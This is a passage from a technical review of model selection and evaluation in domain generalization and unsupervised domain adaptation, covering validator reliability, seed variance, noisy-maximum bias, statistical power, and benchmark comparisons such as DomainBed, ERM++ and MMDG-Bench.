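A hospital that wants to adapt a model has to choose the adaptation method as well as its settings. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice with 13 validators, 10 adaptation methods and more than 80,000 checkpoints, across 11 pairs of training and target domains. The models diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, pneumonia from chest X-rays, or glaucoma from two types of eye image.

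For each pair, the study pooled the checkpoints from all methods. The table gives average target accuracy, with each class weighted equally, for different ways of choosing from this pool.

| Way of choosing | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on 5 labelled brain scans, or 1% of the other images | 74.8 |
| Averaging the predictions of the validators' choices | 78.0 |
| The validator that did best on each pair | 78.2 |
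| Accuracy on 25 labelled brain scans, or 5% of the other images | 79.5 |
| Oracle | 84.5 |

Even the best validator for each pair was more than 6 points below the oracle, and a hospital wouldn't know which one was best. Using very few labels did even worse, while using labels for 25 scans or 5% of the images did slightly better than the best validator. The labelled brain scans came from the same set of about 100 used to measure final accuracy, so the 25-scan result is probably slightly inflated.

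The validators' rankings were also unstable. On one pair of eye-image domains, BNM's rank correlation with target accuracy was 0.88 for one adaptation method and −0.42 for another. On a pair of brain-scan datasets, the validation loss had a correlation of 0.57 within one method but −0.04 across methods. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the pool across methods contained only the ten checkpoints per method that the validator ranked highest, and removing bad models usually lowers a correlation. But a developer has to choose among those top checkpoints. On the same pair of datasets, ClassAMI ranked this pool better than information maximization did (0.24 against 0.16), but the model it selected was less accurate (81.0% against 83.2%).

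A month earlier, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, had proposed combining the validators. Within each adaptation method, every validator nominates its favourite checkpoint. Averaging the predicted probabilities of all the nominees gives a reference label for each target image. The rule then selects the checkpoint that agrees best with these reference labels. If $\tilde y_j$ is the reference label of image $j$ and $m_k$ is the number of images with reference label $k$, the score of candidate $c$ for $K$ classes is

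$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{m_k}\sum_{j:\,\tilde y_j=k}\mathbf{1}[f_c(x_j)=k].$$

On seven pairs of brain-scan and X-ray datasets, this rule picked models with an average accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best single validator, DEVN, and 90.8% for the oracle. Using a reference that averaged every checkpoint in the pool led to 83.0%, so about half of the gain over DEVN didn't depend on the validators.

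Choosing a model by its agreement with the majority works only if the majority is mostly right. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* averaged the nominees' predictions in the same way, but deployed the average itself. In transfer from one X-ray collection to another, the average was only 55.1% accurate, while the model chosen with the best single validator was 74.9% accurate. The July paper tested its rule on these two collections only in the opposite direction, where the average did well.

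### The same inputs with different labels

No validator can work for every shift, however much unlabelled data it uses, because its score depends only on the candidate, the training data and the target inputs. If two target domains have the same inputs but different labels, the validator gives each candidate the same score in both and so selects the same model, which may be right for one domain and wrong for the other.

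Suppose two candidate models for a two-class problem disagree on 30% of the target pictures. Consider two possible target domains with identical pictures but different labels. The first model is always right in one domain, and the second is always right in the other. Each model is right 70% of the time in the domain where the other is always right. Whichever model the validator picks, the regret is zero in one domain and 30 points in the other. The average is 15 points, the same as for picking by coin toss.

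Colored MNIST provides a concrete case. A classifier based on colour and one based on shape agree on 65% and 70% of the images in the two training domains, but on only 30% in the 10% domain. Unlabelled images are therefore enough to show that something has changed. They don't show which classifier to keep. In the real dataset the link between colour and label has reversed, so shape is right 75% of the time and colour 10%. But the same images could have come from a domain where colour is still right 85% of the time, independently of shape. Shape would then be right on

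$$0.30\times0.85+0.70\times0.15=0.36,$$

or 36% of the images, and colour would be the better choice.

Assumptions help by ruling out one of the two possibilities. Under covariate shift, two domains with identical inputs must also have the same label probabilities. Volpi and colleagues' assumption fixes how inputs look within each class, so a developer can infer the class proportions from the inputs. Developers can sometimes defend such an assumption from knowledge of the problem, as when an epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms, but they can't confirm it from the target inputs alone.

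## Random variation and the size of reported gains

Training the same network twice with different random seeds produces two different models. Their accuracies on an unseen domain can differ by more than the gain reported for a new method. A reported gain of one point may therefore be due to luck, even if nobody tuned on target-domain data.

### Where the variation comes from

Suppose the camera team compares ERM with a specialised method and tries 20 hyperparameter combinations for each. If the team repeated the comparison, the result would change for several reasons. A new seed changes the initial weights and the order of the training pictures. A new 80/20 split changes which pictures the team uses to train the models and which it uses to choose among the models. A new random search might find a good learning rate for one method and miss it for the other. The method that did worse might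 also do better at a different fourth camera.

| Source of variation | Covered by retraining the chosen setting with three seeds | Covered by repeating the whole search three times |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | yes | yes |
| Training/validation split | only if the seed also changes the split | yes, if each repetition draws a new split |
| Luck of the hyperparameter search | no | yes |
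| Choice of target domains | no | no |

The usual "± over three seeds" corresponds to the middle column. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared methods that combine inputs such as video and sound. For each method and dataset, they tried the default hyperparameters and ten random combinations, chose one by training-domain validation, and retrained the model with it on two more seeds. The average of the three runs estimates that combination's performance better than a single run does. But if the search missed a good learning rate, all three runs perform worse as a result.

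Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole DomainBed search to measure the random variation that the search itself introduces. They accept error bars over seeds when the goal is to compare the best result of one method with the best result of another.

The number after "±" is the standard deviation between runs in some papers and the standard error of the average in others, including DomainBed. For three runs, the standard error is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt3$.

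### Runs that look alike in validation

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the MultiNLI sentence-inference task. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On held-out MultiNLI examples, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

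McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. On such pairs, accuracy ranged across the models from 0% to 66%, with a standard deviation of 17 points, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% over all the pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first, but not as an unbroken phrase, and is not implied by it.

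*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among these 100 models, those that did well on the misleading pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss surface. The two groups therefore seem to have learned different solutions.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out training-domain data. They distinguish this from cases where using a shortcut improves performance on the training data. On Colored MNIST with the 10% domain as target, any network that fits the training domains well relies on colour, so identically trained networks should all fail in the same way. When identically trained networks behave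 differently on the target, the training data must not have determined which solution they learned.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results for 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. It also reports results for 30 fine-tuning runs of BiT, a larger pretrained network. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation between runs. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The last four rows use artificially altered ImageNet pictures.

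| Test pictures | ResNet-50, mean | ResNet-50, spread | BiT, mean | BiT, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |

ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which runs would do well. The 95% intervals for its correlation with accuracy on the altered images all included zero. Its rank correlation with ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT.

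D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The performance of ten versions that differed only in their random initialization for fine-tuning varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera type supplied only 287 pictures, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample didn't explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007).

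Some of the spread between runs is measurement error, because a finite test set favours some models by chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small network 60,000 times on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and split the test set in half. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. To estimate the real differences between runs, Jordan subtracts the variance that would arise if a network's errors on different pictures were independent:

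$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(e)-\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Var}(e_i)\Big).$$

Here $e$ is a run's error rate on the $n$ test pictures, and $e_i$ is 1 if the run gets picture $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. The variances are across runs. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation fell from 0.15 points to 0.03.

Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet. The estimated real spread was 0.03 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 0.26 on sketches of the same classes. The seeds are practically tied on the ordinary pictures, so training-domain validation can't identify the ones that are really better on sketches.

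### Measurements on current models

Larger models' results on new domains can also vary widely between random seeds. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned the speech recognizer Granite-Speech-2B with six seeds on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The share of words it got wrong on new audiobook recordings varied by only 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, another collection of recordings, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed with the best audiobook result had the worst result. For a version four times as large, fine-tuned with three seeds, the ranges were 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

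Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect of training data or recipe that they had measured. They ran this check only after building five more training sets to improve accuracy. Because only one of the three scores was low, the variation may come from an occasional failed run rather than steady noise, but three runs are too few to tell.

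Safety measurements also vary with the random seed. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the same data had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that certified robustness, which requires a proof that small changes to an input won't alter the prediction, had a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds. Both studies measure something that ordinary validation accuracy doesn't, though neither concerns a new domain.

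### The best of several noisy scores

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores produces a gain even when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true target accuracy of 60%, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent and normal, the highest of $K$ errors is below $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density. The expected highest error is therefore

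$$a_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz.$$

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best score, in points | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

The best of the 20 scores is therefore about 61.9% on average. If a paper selects by target accuracy and reports that same number, its method will appear 1.9 points better than an equally good baseline chosen by training-domain validation. The baseline's validation score will also be too high, but its reported target accuracy will be right on average if the errors in the two scores are independent.

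Testing the selected model on separate target pictures, as DomainBed does, removes only part of the gain. Suppose the error of 1 point combines real differences between seeds, with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.8 points, and measurement error, with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.6. The expected gain on new target pictures is then

$$a_K\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}=1.87\times0.64=1.20\text{ points}.$$

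The selected model is better on this target, but its 1.2-point gain comes from the random seed, not the algorithm. On average, the gain would disappear if the model were retrained with the same hyperparameters and a new seed.

Unequal search budgets have a similar effect when both methods use the oracle. If the new method gets 20 trials and the baseline 5, the new method gains 0.7 points from the larger budget alone. With 100 trials against 5, it gains 1.3 points.

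Repeating the experiment doesn't remove this bias. The best of 20 such scores varies with a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points. If the oracle chooses separately for each of four targets and the researcher repeats the search three times, the reported gain will be about 1.87 points with a standard error of 0.15. The small error bar would make a nonexistent gain look certain. Choosing one candidate for all four targets would halve the noise in each score, and therefore the false gain. This is one reason the oracle's advantage shrank when Yu and colleagues chose hyperparameters jointly for several targets.

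### Claimed gains and DomainBed's standard errors

Papers on domain generalization typically claim improvements of 0.5 to 2 points. DomainBed's results show how much of that could be noise, even without oracle selection. Its preprint reports 36 averages under training-domain validation, covering nine methods on VLCS, PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. The standard error is at least 0.5 points in 20 of the 36, and the largest is 1.5. Pooled across all 36, the standard deviation for one repetition of the search is about 1.1 points.

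With three repetitions per method, the difference between two methods on one dataset has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so it would have to exceed 1.8 points to be significant at the 5% level. On Terra Incognita, for example, MMD scored 49.3% and ERM 47.2%, with standard errors of 1.4 and 0.4. The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so MMD's 2.1-point lead is weak evidence that it is better.

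Error bars based on three repetitions are unreliable. IRM's result on VLCS has a standard error of 0.0, probably because the three results happened to be close together. If results are normally distributed, a standard error estimated from three results can easily be anywhere from a sixth of the true value to nearly twice it.

Averages over several datasets are more precise than results on a single dataset. If the errors on the seven datasets are independent, ERM's overall average has a standard error of 0.13 points. But testing eight specialised methods against ERM on each dataset separately gives 56 comparisons, and about three of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

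If researchers mostly publish significant results, the published gains will also be too large. Suppose a method's true gain is 0.5 points and the standard error is 0.9. Only measured gains above 1.8 points are significant, so every significant gain is at least three and a half times the true gain.

### Paired comparisons

A researcher can reduce the noise by running both methods under the same conditions and analysing the differences. If two methods' results have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is

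$$V=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

When two results each have a standard deviation of 1 point, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 points if they are uncorrelated and 0.6 points if their correlation is 0.8.

Using the same target domains removes the effect of some targets being harder than others, and using the same splits removes some of the random variation in which images are used for training. Using the same seed may help much less. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that training is extremely sensitive to its starting point, so runs of two different algorithms may soon have little in common even if they start from the same weights. A researcher can check this by measuring the correlation between the two algorithms' results across seeds.

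Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives the number of paired runs needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ with 80% probability at the 5% significance level:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

If the runs of two methods are independent and have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, then $V=2\sigma^2$ and each method needs about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs. The table gives this number for a gain of one point, using some of the spreads above and Zaveri's median spread between seeds of 2.25 points on Terra Incognita (1.17 on SVIRO).

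| Standard deviation | Where it comes from | Independent runs per method | Paired runs, if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | BiT on ObjectNet | 4 | 2 |
| 1.1 | one repetition of DomainBed's search, averaged over a dataset's targets | 20 | 10 |
| 2.25 | one setting on one Terra Incognita target | 80 | 40 |
| 4.4 | Greek reasoning | 304 | 152 |

The formula is slightly optimistic for very small samples, and the last row uses a spread estimated from three runs. In the second row, a "run" is a whole search, which involves training 80 networks on a dataset with four domains. Repeating the search 20 times would therefore require training 1,600 networks per method.

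The choice of score also affects how many seeds a comparison needs. Reveron-Fonseca compared two kinds of agent in a small grid world, training each with 30 seeds and testing every saved model three more times. About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate. Using a yes/no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would have required about a hundred, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from randomness in the testing. Counting how many datasets a method wins also discards information, since a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 5.

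### More seeds do not add target domains

A method may help on sketches and hurt on photos. More seeds give a better estimate of each of these effects, but they don't show what the method would do on a new style. Suppose the true gain varies between targets with standard deviation $\sigma_T$, and the measured difference on one target varies between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma_s$. With $T$ targets and $n$ independent seeds per target, the variance of the average gain, as an estimate for new domains, is

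$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{Tn}.$$

If gains have a standard deviation of $\sigma_T=2$ points across targets and $\sigma_s=1.5$ points across seeds, four targets with three seeds each give a standard error of 1.09 points. Increasing to a hundred seeds per target reduces it only to 1.00, while twenty targets with three seeds each reduce it to 0.49. The variation across targets drops out of the standard error if the claim concerns only the four targets in the benchmark, but users of domain generalization care about other domains.

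*Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (2026) tests CAFC, an addition to existing training methods, on four such methods with three seeds each. This gives 12 paired comparisons per dataset, each averaged over the four target domains. CAFC improved results in 10 of the 12 comparisons on PACS and all 12 on VLCS, and the improvement was statistically significant on both datasets. This is good evidence of a gain on these benchmarks, but the comparisons on each dataset share the same four target domains, so they aren't 12 independent tests of how CAFC would do on a new domain.

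*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (Gupta and Sethi, 2026) tests a method that rescales a network's features during training, using four seeds on four datasets with four targets each. For each dataset, Gupta and Sethi average the seeds within each target and treat the four target effects as the data, instead of the 16 combinations of seed and target. Their test calculates how often an average effect at least as large as the observed one would arise if the sign of each target's effect were random. Four effects have $2^4=16$ patterns of signs, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than $2/16=0.125$, even when all four effects point the same way. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six targets.

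They applied the same sign test to the four dataset averages. The method did worse than ERM on all four, by 1.61 points on average, but the p-value was again 0.125, so they don't claim to have shown a difference. A conventional t-interval, which assumes normally distributed effects, ran from −3.17 to −0.04 and just excluded zero, but they had decided that the sign test would take precedence.

A second comparison tested whether learning a separate scale for each training domain was better than sharing one scale. The average difference was −0.13 points, with a 90% interval from −0.43 to 0.17. The interval lies well within the one-point margin that the researchers had set for calling the two versions equivalent. They chose this margin after seeing their first results but before completing the shared-scale runs. The conclusion applies only to the average over these four datasets and relies on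 the normality assumption.

The sample-size formula also applies to the number of target domains. If the true gain varies between targets with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting an average gain of one point takes about 32 target domains, even with unlimited seeds. DomainBed's seven datasets have 31 domains in total, and those within a dataset also serve as training domains for one another, so their results aren't independent.

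## Does honest selection erase the gains of specialised methods?

Many papers report that a specialised method beats ERM on unseen domains. A sceptic could argue that little of this advantage is real:

1. Researchers often tuned the new methods on target data or group-labelled data.
2. When all methods get an equal search and a selection rule that uses neither, specialised methods score about the same as ERM.
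3. The differences that remain are within the noise.

The sceptic concludes that most of the reported advantage came from selection, weak baselines or chance. The cause matters because withholding target labels from researchers would fix a selection problem but not a weak baseline.

### Did researchers tune on target data?

The evidence is strong in two neighbouring fields. Musgrave and colleagues found that 33 of 35 repositories for adaptation methods used target labels in their model-selection code. Teney, Kafle and colleagues found that almost all the VQA-CP methods they reviewed used the test set to select models. On datasets with shortcuts, JTT fell behind ERM when researchers chose models without group labels.

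There is less evidence for domain generalization itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found papers that did not describe their selection rule, so we don't know how those researchers chose their models. Some recent work does disclose its rule. For example, *Moment Alignment* reports accuracy under target-domain selection in its fine-tuning experiments and gives the results under training-domain selection in an appendix for completeness.

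None of this shows how much tuning on the target affected the reported gains. A method tuned that way might still have shown a gain if it had been selected without target data. Measuring the effect requires running the same methods under both kinds of selection rule, as DomainBed does.

### DomainBed's comparison of methods

The table gives each method's target accuracy in the DomainBed preprint, averaged over the seven datasets.

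| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

Under training-domain validation, the best specialised method beats ERM by 0.2 points, and six of the eight score below ERM. No method beats ERM by more than a point under any of the three selection rules. These results support the claim that, with an equal hyperparameter search and an honest selection rule, these eight methods perform about as well as ERM.

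But honest selection explains little of the lost advantage. Even with oracle selection, which uses target labels for every method, the best one leads ERM by only 0.5 points. Selecting without those labels cuts that lead by 0.3 points. Since papers typically claim gains of 0.5 to 2 points, most of the advantage had already gone once ERM got the same network, data and hyperparameter search as the other methods.

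Selection matters far more when only one of the methods being compared has access to target data, as the comparison of IRM and ERM on Colored MNIST showed. Averaged over all seven datasets, MMD with oracle selection beats ERM with training-domain validation by 2.4 points, more than a typical published gain.

The averages also depend on Colored MNIST, where IRM gains so much from the oracle. On the other six datasets, CORAL is the best method under all three rules. It leads ERM by 0.3 points under training-domain validation, 0.8 under leave-one-domain-out and 0.3 under the oracle. Its lead is small, but no smaller when target labels are withheld.

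DomainBed's ERM also beat the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in earlier papers on four datasets:

| Dataset | Best earlier result | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| PACS | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect four reasons. They used a ResNet-50, while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18. They also altered the training pictures with random crops and colour changes, tuned carefully, and on Rotated MNIST used all the digits instead of a subset of 1,000. They did not measure these effects separately. This second comparison is therefore evidence that earlier baselines were weak, but not that the earlier methods were useless. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that some of those methods might still beat ERM with the same improvements.

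### ERM++

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the baseline further without using domain labels in the loss. It trains the network until accuracy on held-out training-domain data stops improving, then cuts the learning rate to a tenth, and ends the run at the third such plateau. It then retrains the network for the same length on all the training-domain data, including the held-out part. It also starts from better pretrained weights, trains the new final layer before the rest of the network, and averages the weights over the course of training. It uses DomainBed's default learning rate and batch size without searching for better values.

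On five of DomainBed's datasets, ERM++ averaged 68.9% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for ERM and 64.5% for CORAL. The best earlier result was 68.1%, from combining SWAD with MIRO, which keeps a network's features close to those it had after pretraining.

The most informative experiment adds existing methods to both baselines. DIWA, one of the three, averages the weights of many separately trained networks.

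| Added method | Gain over ERM | Gain over ERM++ |
|---|---|---|
| MIRO | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| SWAD | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| DIWA | 3.8 | 0.4 |

SWAD's gain in the right-hand column is measured against a version of ERM++ that keeps its validation data separate, because SWAD needs those data to choose its averaging window. The datasets and added methods are the same in both columns, so the change in gains comes from the baseline. Some of that change occurs because ERM++ already averages weights, which leaves less for a second form of averaging to add.

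Researchers first presented weight averaging for unseen domains as a method that beats ERM, but ERM++ includes it in the baseline. Without it, ERM++ drops to 65.9%, below SWAD's 66.9% though still above CORAL. Whether specialised methods have an advantage therefore depends partly on which techniques count as ordinary good training.

ERM++ also has an advantage that its rivals lacked. With the standard pretrained weights it scores 67.6%, half a point below MIRO with SWAD. Teterwak and colleagues picked the better weights after comparing four sets by their average accuracy on the target domains:

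| Pretrained weights | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 66.6 |
| AugMix (chosen) | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| Meal V2 | 80.7 | 68.3 |
| ResNet A1 | 80.4 | 62.3 |

The recipe sets its training length without target results, but this choice of weights relied on them. A developer who chose weights by ImageNet accuracy would have taken Meal V2 and lost only 0.1 points. Choosing A1, which is almost as accurate on ImageNet, would have lost 6.1 points.

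### Rankings after a change of pretraining

Yu and colleagues re-ran ERM and nine other methods under a protocol meant to leak less information about the target. They replaced ImageNet pretraining with pretraining that uses no class labels, and on the two largest datasets they tested each model on two target domains. For each method they tried ten hyperparameter combinations, chose one by training-domain validation and reran it with two more seeds. The table gives ERM's average accuracy over five datasets and each method's difference from it.

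| Method | Original protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| SWAD | +3.3 | +3.3 | +2.0 |
| CORAL | +1.3 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| Fishr | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| SagNet | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Mixup | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| RSC | −0.6 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| GroupDRO | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| IRM | −2.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| MMD | −3.8 | +0.2 | −4.8 |

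From the first column to the second, Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across training domains, falls from third place to eighth. RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most so that it has to use others, rises from seventh to second. Fishr's drop in rank exaggerates the change in its accuracy relative to ERM, which was only 0.9 points, compared with 2.8 for RSC. With the vision transformer, RSC is again second, but only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh.

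The selection rule was training-domain validation throughout, so the reshuffling does not measure the effect of honest selection. It does show that a small lead over ERM may disappear when the pretraining or protocol changes. Some of the reshuffling also arises because the first column combines results from several papers that used different searches.

SWAD is the clear exception. It came first in all three lists and beat ERM on all five datasets in each. It also came first when Yu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the two largest datasets. Part of its lead in the first column comes from longer training on DomainNet. Its average lead falls from 3.3 points to 2.7 if we use Cha and colleagues' result for ERM trained equally long. Under the new protocol, both methods had the same number of updates, and SWAD still led by 3.3 and 2.0 points.

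SWAD uses no target data, so honest selection doesn't erase its gain. A sceptic could reply that SWAD ignores domain labels and would help train almost any network. The sceptic's claim would then be narrower, that honest selection erases the gains of methods that use domain labels to correct for differences between domains. Most of these methods in the table do no better than ERM. CORAL's leads of 1.3 and 2.1 points with a ResNet-50 count against even the narrower claim, but they shrink to 0.1 with the vision transformer.

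### Recognizing activities from phone sensors

In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) tested whether the pattern holds outside image classification. Their networks recognize activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. The target domain is a different dataset in one setting and a different phone position on the body in the other. In 410,400 training runs, they combined four kinds of network with 13 training objectives, five ways of initializing the weights and four versions of the architecture. They chose hyperparameters and checkpoints using only training domains.

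When Napoli and Borin changed only the objective, none of the twelve alternatives was significantly better than ERM in either setting. Several were significantly worse when the dataset changed. ERM++ came closest to a significant improvement, with a gain of 0.8 points. These results agree with DomainBed's, and come from different data and a much larger experiment.

Combinations of methods did better. ERM++ together with DDG, an architectural change that adapts the network's filters to each input, beat plain ERM by 2.9 points when the dataset changed. Adding pretraining on unlabelled sensor data to these two gave a gain of 4.9 points when the phone's position changed.

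These two figures are somewhat too high because Napoli and Borin trained each combination honestly but then ranked all 260 combinations by target accuracy. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because DDG appears in all of the ten best combinations in the first setting and in nine of the ten best in the second.

They also compared their chosen checkpoints with the ones an oracle would have chosen. When they changed objective, initialization and architecture together, training-domain validation captured 53% of the gain available to the oracle in the first setting and only 26% in the second. Equal scores under an honest rule can therefore mean either that the specialised method produced no better models, or that it did and the rule failed to select them, as happened in *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*.

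The small leads under oracle selection in DomainBed suggest that most methods did not produce much better models for a selection rule to pick. When a method does produce them, a better rule would help, but such rules have been hard to find. Zaveri changed only the selection rule, keeping the training method fixed, and gained 0.1 points on average.

### MMDG-Bench

In May 2026, Dong and colleagues published MMDG-Bench, a benchmark that compares ERM with eight methods for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and selected models by training-domain validation. Their results are the strongest evidence against the sceptical view that honest selection erases the gains of specialised methods, although Dong and colleagues largely share that view and call the gains over ERM "marginal" in their abstract.

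The table covers the ten settings with several training domains. It gives accuracy averaged over the target domains. "Motion" means optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves between frames.

| Task and inputs | ERM | Best specialised method | Lead | Methods above ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions: video, sound | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 5.1 | 7 of 8 |
| Kitchen actions: video, motion | 62.9 | 67.2 (MBCD) | 4.3 | 8 of 8 |
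| Kitchen actions: sound, motion | 57.3 | 63.0 (MOOSA) | 5.6 | 8 of 8 |
| Kitchen actions: all three | 63.0 | 68.1 (SimMMDG) | 5.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures: video, sound | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 2.0 | 5 of 8 |
| The same: video, motion | 68.1 | 71.3 (MOOSA) | 3.2 | 8 of 8 |
| The same: sound, motion | 55.6 | 58.8 (MBCD) | 3.2 | 8 of 8 |
| The same: all three | 67.9 | 71.4 (CMRF) | 3.5 | 8 of 8 |
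| Motor faults: vibration, sound | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 8.3 | 7 of 8 |
| Sentiment: video, sound, text | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 1.0 | 4 of 8 |

The gains are "marginal" on the sentiment task but not elsewhere. The specialised methods beat ERM in 71 of 80 comparisons. Taking the best of the eight methods in each row exaggerates the lead, but fixing one method in advance would not have removed it. MOOSA beat ERM in all ten settings, by 3.5 points on average. CMRF and JAT also beat it in all ten, by smaller margins. On motor faults, MOOSA led on each of the four target domains, by 6.8 to 9.1 points.

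There are reasons to discount these gains somewhat. The ten settings use only four collections of domains, so the 71 wins are far from independent. The ranking of methods also changes between tasks. MBCD was best on kitchen videos in two settings but did worse than ERM on motor faults, so a developer would have to guess which method suits the new task.

Earlier tuning on target data may also account for part of the lead. Each search included the method's default hyperparameters, and since earlier work in this field mostly used action recognition, those defaults may reflect target results on the same or similar videos. That would not easily explain the lead on motor faults, which is the largest.

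Finally, the baseline is plain ERM. MOOSA adds training tasks, predicting one kind of input from another and reassembling shuffled pieces, that don't need domain labels. A recipe like ERM++, adapted to several kinds of input, might close part of the gap. The results show that specialised methods can beat plain ERM under honest selection, but they don't show that these methods would beat the strongest simple baseline.

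### Starting from large pretrained models

Many recent methods start from CLIP, a network that was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images and can classify images without further training. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) compared such methods on five DomainBed datasets and also reported results for the images that the pretrained network matched poorly to their labels.

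| Method | All pictures | Poorly matched pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 45.8 |
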